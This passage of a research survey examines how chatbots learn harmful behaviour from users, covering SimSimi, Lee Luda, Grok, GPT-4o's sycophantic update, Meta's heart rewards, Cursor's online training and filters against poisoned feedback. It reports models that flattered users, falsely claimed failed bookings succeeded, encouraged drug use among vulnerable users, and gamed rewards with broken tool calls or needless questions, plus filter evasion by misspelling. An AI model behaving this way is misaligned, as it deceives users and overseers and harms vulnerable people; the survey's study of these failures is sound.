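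The panel also made mistakes. It gave a score of 0.0 to a sentence that used slang to urge Korean men to kill themselves, perhaps because its members did not recognise the slang. A classifier trained on such labels learns that the sentence is harmless. Shin and colleagues suggest adding an expert check.

Song, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, also written with the company, looked at English conversations from 2019 to 2021. Ten users who had passed attention tests labelled each item in a sample of what people had taught SimSimi, and 25.4% of the items were classed as offensive. This figure measures what users taught, not how often SimSimi repeated it, but a developer who accepted such lessons unchecked would store about one offensive item for every three acceptable ones.

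Users also tried to get round the filter. In about 6.25 million exchanges, SimSimi declined to answer 319,059 messages it flagged as inappropriate. In 26,930 cases the user then sent a slightly altered version, such as "sûck" for "suck", and 73.6% of these attempts got an ordinary answer. The true success rate may be lower, because Song and colleagues counted any new message that differed by one or two characters, so changing "suck" to "duck" would count as beating the filter.

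They then built a classifier that depends less on spelling. They trained it to treat each sentence as similar to a copy with some words hidden at random, which pushes it to use the rest of the sentence when an offensive word is missing or disguised. When they introduced typing errors into 30% of the words in a standard set of Wikipedia comments, its accuracy fell by 3.3%, compared with 5.7% for an ordinary classifier.

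The classifier, which was trained on Wikipedia comments, correctly labelled 74.4% of the taught pairs in SimSimi's own data. A program that labelled every pair harmless would have scored 74.6%, because about three quarters of the pairs were harmless, but it would have caught no abuse. The published scores imply that the classifier caught about 80% of the offensive pairs and wrongly flagged about 28% of the harmless ones, so roughly half of the pairs it flagged were harmless.

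People could check the doubtful cases, but SimSimi had more than 100 million unlabelled sentences, and labelling them all at ten votes each would take over a billion judgements. On SimSimi's App Store page, the developer acknowledges that "perfect safety cannot be guaranteed" and gives this as the reason for the app's age limit. Because someone taught the app to say things like "I'm watching you", the developer also assures users there that it cannot see them through the camera.

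### Lee Luda and other people's messages

In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, on Facebook Messenger. The Korea Times' *Chatbot controversy* (2021) reported over 400,000 users, while Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reported more than 750,000 within a month.

Much of what Luda said came from people who had never spoken to it. Scatter Lab had another app, Science of Love, where customers paid for an analysis of how much affection their conversations showed. They submitted these conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. Scatter Lab trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion of the messages, from some 600,000 users. Luda answered people by choosing a message from a database of about 100 million written by women in their twenties.

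This design can turn an innocent message into a hateful reply. Suppose a woman once texted her boyfriend "disgusting" about a bad meal. If the program later chose that message to answer a question about lesbians, the reply would express a prejudice she may never have held. Other messages were no doubt prejudiced to begin with. Nobody outside the company can say how many of Luda's hateful replies came from each kind of message.

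Luda's replies are well documented. Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues (Comprehensive)* that Luda called lesbians "creepy" and said that Black people looked creepy. When asked what should happen if someone was disabled, it answered, "They have no choice but to die." Users also said that Luda had revealed real names and detailed addresses.

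Some of Luda's users also tried to corrupt it. The Korea Times (2021) reported that people drew it into sexual conversations and explained online how they had "trained" it to take part. Because of such stories, people often group Luda with Tay as a bot that learned abuse from its users, but the regulator's findings describe a different source, the messages from the older apps. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, wrote on 8 January 2021 that the company was preparing to train Luda towards better conversations and expected the first results within the quarter. If that training had not yet taken effect, the users who boasted of training Luda had probably only steered it during their own chats.

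Scatter Lab's main precaution against offensive replies was a keyword filter. Kim conceded that it was "not possible to block all inappropriate conversations with keywords". "They have no choice but to die", for example, contains no word that a filter could sensibly ban. With Tay in mind, he said Luda would learn from appropriate signals about which language was bad. But the company had already given the bot a hundred million private sentences to choose from, and was relying on the filter while it worked on something better.

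Lee Jae-woong, founder of the internet company Daum, proposed that Scatter Lab suspend Luda, test it for discrimination and hate, and resume the service only if it passed. The company suspended the service on 11 or 12 January (reports differ), about three weeks after launch.

### A penalty for privacy

South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, on 28 April 2021. That is roughly 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company had used. Jo describes the fine in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* as the first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information.

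The regulator found eight violations, all in how Scatter Lab handled data. The older apps had told users that their data might be used for "new service development". The regulator decided that users could not have understood from this phrase that a chatbot would one day send their messages to strangers. Scatter Lab had also collected data from children under 14 without their guardians' consent, kept the data of users who had left, and posted 1,431 messages containing names and places on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The company had told the press that it deleted names, phone numbers and addresses before training, but the regulator found that it had trained the model without deleting or encrypting them.

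None of the eight violations concerned what Luda said about lesbians, disabled people or Black people. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent, the bot could have given the same replies without breaking the rules that the regulator applied. Those rules may still have affected safety indirectly, because a company that has to ask people whether a chatbot may repeat their private messages will probably collect fewer of them and has a reason to check what they contain. However, messages collected with consent could still be unfit to send to someone else.

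Users of the older apps also sued, and the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for them on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found no clear and meaningful consent. It rejected the company's arguments that it had adequately disguised people's identities and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research. Awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won a person, according to Lee (2025), *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Hogan Lovells lists Scatter Lab's appeal as pending.

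Damages like these could cost a developer far more than the fine did. Only the plaintiffs receive them, but if all 600,000 people had won the smallest award, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, about 580 times the fine. Like the fine, the damages were for the use of people's messages, so the people the bot insulted get nothing from them.

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022 with a model that wrote new sentences instead of choosing from stored ones, and with software to detect abusive conversations. It also introduced an ethics checklist for its chatbots. Luda no longer sent strangers a real person's stored messages, but a model that writes its own sentences can still reproduce parts of its training data.

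### Grok and the posts it was answering

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to people on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies on X.

In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to the code that prepares Grok's instructions and context. The company wrote that for 16 hours, old code had made the bot susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. The instructions told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

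If that is right, Grok's weights did not change that day, so it did not learn antisemitism from users. It was responding to hostile posts in its context, under instructions to match them. Filtering the training data would have made no difference, but an output filter might have caught the worst replies. One might also have caught the sentences that users dictated to Tay.

xAI's explanation is plausible, since a change of instructions takes effect at once, but it puts too much weight on the users. xAI told the model to match their tone, and the model must already have been able to praise Hitler when prompted in this way. The explanation also comes from the company whose conduct is in question, and outsiders cannot inspect the code that was running, so it is weaker evidence than the findings on Lee Luda, where a regulator investigated the data, or the studies of SimSimi, whose maker opened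 its logs to researchers. For Boyfriend Maker, the only evidence is press reports, because 36You never publicly answered the allegations.

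## How can users' approval teach a model to behave badly?

Tay, SimSimi and Lee Luda repeated abuse that people had written. A model can also learn harmful behaviour that no user wrote or wanted to spread. This can happen when a developer trains it on users' approval, because people sometimes approve of answers that please them but serve them badly, and training then makes such answers more common.

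### Why people reward answers that serve them badly

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he walked out of his sister's wedding after a quarrel, and asks whether he was right. One answer suggests that he apologise, and another praises him for standing his ground. If he gives the second a thumbs up, he is honestly reporting which one he liked, so there would be no reason to filter out his rating as abuse or false feedback. But a model trained on many such ratings will learn to side with whoever is asking.

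In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this and how it affects people. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was wrong, choosing only posts where the vote went against the writer. Eleven leading models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. In a separate experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or did not. Those who got the affirming version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted that version more and were keener to use it again.

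In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of the flattering answers about 9% higher. Training can turn a modest preference like this into a strong habit, because it keeps moving the model towards whatever scores higher. The experiment recorded what people intended just after a chat, so it doesn't show how many went on to damage a relationship.

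*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ratings from real use. It uses a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for chats that might distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's moral judgements or decisions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of the conversations (about one in 1,300), most often because Claude had validated what the user already believed. Chats that carried any of these risks got more thumbs up than average. Chats with signs of actual harm generally got ratings well below average, but ratings were still above average when the user had come to believe something false.

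That exception makes sense, because a woman who regrets sending a message that the chatbot drafted knows that something went wrong and can press thumbs down. But a man whom it has convinced that his colleagues are spying on him thinks it has helped him. Ratings therefore guard poorly against false beliefs, since the most thoroughly misled people have no reason to complain. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, calls sycophancy "a predictable failure mode" of training on such preferences.

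### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when the company tested them separately. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. Starting from 30%, two changes that each add five percentage points to the weight of users' ratings could therefore look harmless when tested separately, yet together make the flattering answer score higher.

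OpenAI admitted that, beyond complimenting users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The reporters and their colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and learned that engineers had built many candidate versions. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

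The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. In OpenAI's milder account, testers felt the behaviour was "slightly" off and worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. Both accounts agree that the company weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

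The A/B test was weak evidence that the update was safe, because it measured whether users approved of a model that OpenAI had trained partly to win their approval. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI overruled its testers, whose judgement was one of the few checks that did not depend on pleasing the user.

The company also had reason to expect this kind of harm. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had described the danger in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told them more generally that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Unlike Microsoft, which overlooked the command that let strangers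 dictate Tay's tweets, OpenAI had a warning from its own staff about the version it released.

It is less certain how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI wrote that the ratings had "likely" amplified it and that other changes, including memory in some cases, may have contributed. The employees who spoke to the Times were more definite, saying that the flattery came from giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Neither account reports a comparison between HH and a copy trained the same way but without the ratings, which would settle the question.

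Users complained publicly almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. The version it restored, called GG, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

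The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show how much harm excessive agreement might do, but nobody has established what part ratings played in them.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done

OpenAI published two sets of promises within about a week of the release, first in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then in the longer account of 2 May. Later documents and reporting show what became of some of them:

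- OpenAI promised to train its models away from sycophancy and to test for it before release. It has at least done the training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model that became ChatGPT's default in August 2025, quotes OpenAI's explanation that it scored answers for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use, and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document for that model, claims "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy.
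- It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it learns from feedback. The score for sycophancy counteracts flattery, but it does not reveal how much a thumbs up now counts.
- It promised broader evaluations. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its own standards.
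- It promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities. By the end of November 2025 they could choose among several, such as "candid" and "quirky". This keeps the promise, although a user who wants flattery may simply choose the friendliest.
- It promised to explain even minor updates and their known limitations. The October addendum is one example, since it compares two versions of the same default model.
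- It promised to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Published scores are poor evidence on this point, because they don't show whether a bad score would have stopped the release.
- It planned an extra test phase for volunteers "in some cases". OpenAI could keep so loose a promise by doing very little.

The training seems to have helped. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a Stanford team and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

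But some users found the new model cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal honestly by making a more useful product, but flattery also brings people back, so the goal preserves the incentive that helped HH win.

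### An experiment with simulated users

The GPT-4o update changed many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of approval. Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had tested that effect under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on the approval of users simulated by other language models.

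After each conversation, the simulated user rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, without anyone instructing it to manipulate or deceive. They then had the new version hold fresh conversations and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

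The experiments covered four settings. In one, users sought help with a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, and the model learned to encourage it. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, users raised political questions, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In the fourth, the model tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking system failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

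Most people seeking help with an addiction probably wouldn't reward encouragement to continue. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with a population in which only some users rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when these vulnerable users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them to continue, while treating nearly everyone else properly.

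Suppose vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement 9 and good advice 5, while other users rate them 2 and 7. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 6.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement gets 2.14. Giving harmful encouragement to vulnerable users and good advice to the rest gets 7.04, so training for approval favours this strategy whenever the model can tell the two groups apart. The average is less than a tenth of a point higher than when everyone gets good advice, so a developer who watches the average would hardly notice the change.

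The model usually read notes about each user before answering, and notes on vulnerable users described them as gullible or dependent. In one demonstration, a man who had gone three days without methamphetamine asked whether to take a little to get through the week. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as too reliant on the chatbot, but urged him not to when they described him as open to other ways of coping.

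The model also learned to identify vulnerable users from other cues. In a variant where vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, it used favourite colour. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by how they replied. It made more mistakes in that variant, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users, compared with 20% of those with others. Leaving personal notes out of the context would therefore not have removed the danger.

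Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had never included written reasoning. A developer checking this reasoning for malice would mostly have found claims that the advice would help the user.

The experiment is limited because its users were all simulated, its booking system always failed, and users who took harmful advice then had a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. The models were small by today's standards, though the researchers saw similar results with larger ones of up to 27 billion weights. The study shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in commercial products. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers may be enough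 to cause it, and that some users plausibly do reward them.

### Why safety data and filtering only partly helped

Williams and colleagues found that adding safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They used public collections of good and bad answers that other researchers had compiled. A likely reason is that safety training hardly conflicts with what the model learns from users' approval. A model can learn to refuse a stranger who asks for help with a crime and also learn to encourage a lonely gambler who wants permission to gamble.

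The safety data improved the model's scores on standard tests, which was worse than having no effect, because a developer might have taken the scores as proof that the problem was solved. The sycophancy tests checked, for example, whether a model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested a wrong one, but they did not include a dependent user asking for permission to gamble. Even without the safety data, the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than before that training. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward for GPT-5. If the company also relies on that score to test the result, it runs a similar risk, because a model can learn to score well while remaining sycophantic in situations the score doesn't cover.

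The second remedy was to filter the training data. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, checked each conversation and removed those with harmful answers, whatever the user had thought of them. This filter assessed the model's own conduct, whereas a filter against hostile users checks for bad messages or false ratings. Williams and colleagues tried four versions. The first gave GPT-4o mini a general instruction, the second gave it a set of written principles, and the third had it score harm from 1 to 5 and removed everything above 2. The fourth used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently the best.

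The filter fell short for two reasons. In the booking setting, the judge missed the subtler behaviour. It caught the model's false claims of success, and the model stopped making them. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users who dropped the plan never asked about the failed booking, so they did not mark the model down. The judge missed this even though the researchers had shown it the failed booking and told it that hiding errors counted as deception. The filter blocked one way of winning approval, but training still rewarded approval, so the model learned another way that the judge did not recognise.

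In the settings about addiction and politics, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and those it let through were much milder. But a model trained on these borderline cases produced plainly harmful answers. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a general tendency as well as particular answers. If a slightly too indulgent answer counts as good and a slightly firmer one as bad, the model learns to be more indulgent, and may become more indulgent than any example it has seen.

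A developer can therefore remove every conversation that looks harmful on its own and still train the model to behave harmfully. To prevent this, the developer would also have to change which behaviour the remaining ratings reward.

### Hearts at Meta

Meta tried a comparable method with real users of its chatbot, Meta AI, who can react to an answer with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a large Llama model, all with reward signals for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The predicted chance of a heart had a weight of zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

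In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the second version got 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third got 28% more. Users put a heart on only about one answer in a thousand, so the 28% gain is roughly 280 extra hearts per million answers. But on Meta's own measures, helpfulness fell by 4% in the second version and 16% in the third, and safety also declined. The claim in the paper's introduction that hearts increase "while maintaining helpfulness and safety" is therefore somewhat overstated for the second version and inaccurate for the third.

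The models became more cheerful and also said goodbye more often. Users often give a heart as they leave, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% in the first version to 2.8% in the third. The third version had learned to say goodbye even when there had been no pleasant conversation. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said "Bye!" turn after turn.

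HH, by contrast, had been too eager to keep people talking. The two companies rewarded different signs of approval and their models developed opposite habits, so knowing that a developer trains on approval is not enough to predict which fault will appear. A developer has to examine when people give the reaction it counts as approval, as Meta's researchers did by reading examples.

The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to an answer that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried removing such examples with a safety classifier, but this made only a marginal difference. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. This was reasonable because it acts on what the model is rewarded for, but safety still declined, so the correction was incomplete. They suggest addressing the goodbyes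 by rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness, so that a model could not gain hearts by being less helpful.

Users' written replies can be more informative than a heart. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, another group at Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), examined a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of users' messages were praise, while 26.5% retried a request with a correction or clarification. The group had a model rewrite the disappointing answer using the follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. They discarded rewrites that scored worse than the original, and found that the data helped little without this filtering.

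A developer can learn what an answer lacked from a user's request for more statistics, but a heart shows only that the user liked something. The method raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8% in mathematics tests where simulated users pointed out which step looked wrong. But people can also ask for worse answers, for example by telling the chatbot to stop mentioning the risks of a plan.

Jin and colleagues also summarised each user's preferences from past conversations and rewarded answers that suited that person. This is useful when one user wants short answers and another wants detail. But it also gives the model a description of the person and a reward for pleasing them, which is what the model needed to learn bad behaviour in the experiment with simulated users. Williams and colleagues warn that personalisation gone wrong can look just like a hidden fault that appears only for certain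 people.

### New weights every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on users' reactions faster than OpenAI or Meta has described. Its earlier system suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever *p* is below 25%.

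The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That means the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the main gain was that programmers saw fewer bad ones.

In 2026 Cursor extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs automatic tests for serious regressions, and releases the result. In an A/B test, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and answers came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, and the post gives neither sample sizes nor margins of error.

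It does report two failures. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally filtered out of its training data any example in which the model wrote the call incorrectly. Composer therefore learned to write a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad examples.

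In the second, subtler failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user unnecessary questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Asking questions was therefore a safe option, much like silence in the earlier system, where Cursor wanted the model to hold back. The number of edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

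Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. People trying to finish their work are "less forgiving", so each trick "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument is strongest for programming, because people can run the code, see that it fails and delete it. It also holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues say themselves. The reward failed to do this when Composer asked needless questions, and Cursor's staff found the fault by watching how often the model edited code.

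Users who can't check an answer expose far fewer of its faults. Programmers may keep code with a hidden security flaw for months, and Cursor would count it as a success while it stayed in the project. Users who do notice a fault may not report it in a way that affects the reward. Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye, and Meta's researchers found the habit by reading the answers. The public exposed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but did so by complaining on social media, after the A/B test had shown that users liked the model.

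The short cycle limits how long a known fault lasts, because Cursor can release a correction the same day. But OpenAI needed a weekend of public use to recognise the problem with HH. In that time, Cursor could have released about nine more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

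## How well can a developer separate helpful users from hostile ones?

The users whose approval pushed GPT-4o towards flattery mostly liked the answers they rewarded. Other users lie in their feedback, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's ratings can change a model's behaviour for everyone. In response, a developer can work out which users to trust and train only on what they send. This works fairly well when honest users outnumber hostile ones on a given subject. When they don't, the developer needs some check that does not come from users.

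### Judging messages, users or both

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied the problem on a simple task. Users send messages and label each one as safe or unsafe, and the developer trains a classifier on those labels. Hostile users mislabel messages so that the classifier learns, for instance, that abuse is safe.

One way to catch users' false labels is to judge each message alone. The developer divides the messages into several groups, trains a model on all the groups but one, and has it predict the labels in the group left out. Repeating this for each group gives every message a prediction from a model that did not train on it. If a user marked "you are an idiot" as safe and the model predicts that it is unsafe, the developer reverses the label or discards the message. The final classifier then trains on the corrected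 data.

A single mismatch between a user's label and the model's prediction is weak evidence of hostility, because both the model and honest users make mistakes. But hostile users tend to mislabel messages repeatedly, so the developer can measure how often each user's labels differ from the model's predictions and discard everything from users who exceed a set proportion. This also discards those users' correct labels. Ju and colleagues therefore tried discarding everything from only the worst users, then removing individual suspicious messages from everyone else.

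They also tried a gentler combination, which gives each message a score:

score = *a* × (the message's trust score) + (1 − *a*) × (the average trust score of the user's other messages)

The trust score is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label. If a user labels a message safe and the model gives it a 60% chance of being safe, the trust score is 0.6. The developer chooses *a*, which sets how much weight the message gets relative to the user's record, from 0 (only the record counts) to 1 (only the message counts).

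Suppose *a* is 0.5 and two users each send a message with a trust score of 0.6. If the first user's other messages average 0.9, the first message's adjusted score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If the second user's average 0.2, the second message's adjusted score is 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first message and drops the second, although the model originally gave both the same score.

A patient attacker could exploit this by building up a good record first. A user with an average of 0.9 can label a message safe when the model gives it only a 15% chance of being safe, and the label will still score 0.525 and pass. The simulated attackers in the experiments did not build up a good record first, so the results do not show how well the method would work against attackers who do.

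### A test with simulated hostile users

Ju and colleagues built a benchmark called SafetyMix to compare these filters. It uses messages written by paid workers, a tenth of them abusive. Half are ordinary and half are deliberately hard to classify, such as insults that contain no rude words. The researchers assigned about ten messages to each simulated user and altered the labels to suit that type of user. Each classifier was trained on 200 messages and tested on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. The reported error rate is the average of the error rates for abusive and harmless messages, so a classifier that called everything harmless would score 50%.

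Helpful users labelled everything correctly. The standard hostile user reversed 80% of labels. Other types did the same with harder messages, labelled mostly at random, marked everything safe, or marked everything unsafe. The most troublesome type sent only subtle abuse and marked all of it as safe. Hostile users made up half of all users in each test that included them.

| Filter | Helpful users only | Half reverse most labels | Half label mostly at random | Half send only abuse marked safe |
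|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Message removal | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| User removal | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| User and message removal | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of bad data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Against users who reversed most labels, removing suspicious messages cut the error rate from 31% to 19%. Removing suspicious users as well cut it to 12%, not far from the 8% that a perfect filter would achieve. Removing users alone did worse than removing messages alone, so a user's record was most useful as additional evidence about each message.

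The best filter caught 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were good. When every user was helpful, discarding this good data lowered performance by just one percentage point, which is a small loss to accept for protection if a developer expects many attackers.

### Abuse marked as safe

When hostile users sent only subtle abuse and marked it as safe, five of the six filters that Ju and colleagues tried raised the classifier's error rate from 21% without a filter to between 28% and 38%. The sixth, which blends the user's label with the model's own prediction instead of removing anything, left the rate at 21%.

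The likely reason is that the filters learned from the data they were supposed to clean. If a tenth of the helpful users' 100 or so messages were abusive, the training data held about ten abusive messages marked correctly and about 100 abusive messages marked as safe. A model trained on this mixture learns that subtle abuse is safe, so its predictions match the hostile users' labels and contradict the helpful users' correct ones. Message removal caught only 12% of the bad examples, and 71% of what it discarded was good.

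User removal caught 63% of the bad examples and discarded no good ones, yet it produced the worst classifier. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly because there were no correctly labelled examples of this subtle abuse. It is still unclear why removing many of the false labels did more harm than leaving them in.

The failure matters because its conditions resemble ordinary chatbot use. People don't label their own messages, so a developer who trains a model to imitate them treats every message as acceptable unless something flags it. Ju and colleagues therefore tested the filters on 527 messages that people had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, after paid reviewers had judged which were bad. They used a safety classifier already trained on other data to recognise abuse. Combining its output for a message with its outputs for the user's other messages identified bad messages better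 than judging each message alone. The test did not show whether a chatbot trained on the filtered messages would behave better.

The SafetyMix percentages are a poor guide to what a company would achieve today. The classifier had 128 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers kept the training data small to make the task hard, and few products have an audience that is half hostile. The researchers also didn't test whether mistakes built up over repeated rounds of training.

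### What BlenderBot 3's users sent

Meta had a chance to use these ideas on a real product, BlenderBot 3. Shuster and colleagues describe how people could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and after a thumbs down could say whether it was off topic, nonsensical, rude or like spam. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said. The team planned from the start to filter this data by user.

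In their 2023 paper on BlenderBot 3x, the chatbot's successor, Xu and colleagues reported more than 353,000 conversations, 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. They analysed the first 227,637 conversations in detail and called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total and contained 29% of what people wrote. A conversation of average length, about 23 messages, needed only two flagged messages to count as adversarial, so the group must include both determined attackers and people who merely swore twice.

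The hostile share also depended on publicity. Adversarial conversations were much rarer in a small trial before launch, for which Meta recruited users through advertising. After the bot drew attention in newspapers and on social media, many more people tried to provoke it, often about politics or Meta's chief executive. A company that estimates hostility from a quiet trial may therefore badly underestimate how much it will face after a public launch.

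Three paid reviewers judged each message in a sample. They rated 75.4% of people's messages in standard conversations as good, but only 45.5% of those in adversarial conversations. A developer who trained a chatbot to imitate people's messages from the adversarial conversations would mostly be teaching it from bad examples.

Users' flags were only slightly less reliable in adversarial conversations than in standard ones. Reviewers judged 50% of the replies flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 44% in standard conversations. Many people who were rude to the bot evidently rated it in good faith. A developer who discards every rating from anyone who swears will lose much usable feedback, and may do better to keep separate trust scores for each user's messages and ratings.

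Even a sincere thumbs up was only modest evidence of quality. Reviewers approved of 89.7% of the replies that users had liked, compared with 82.5% of unrated replies.

### Training BlenderBot 3x

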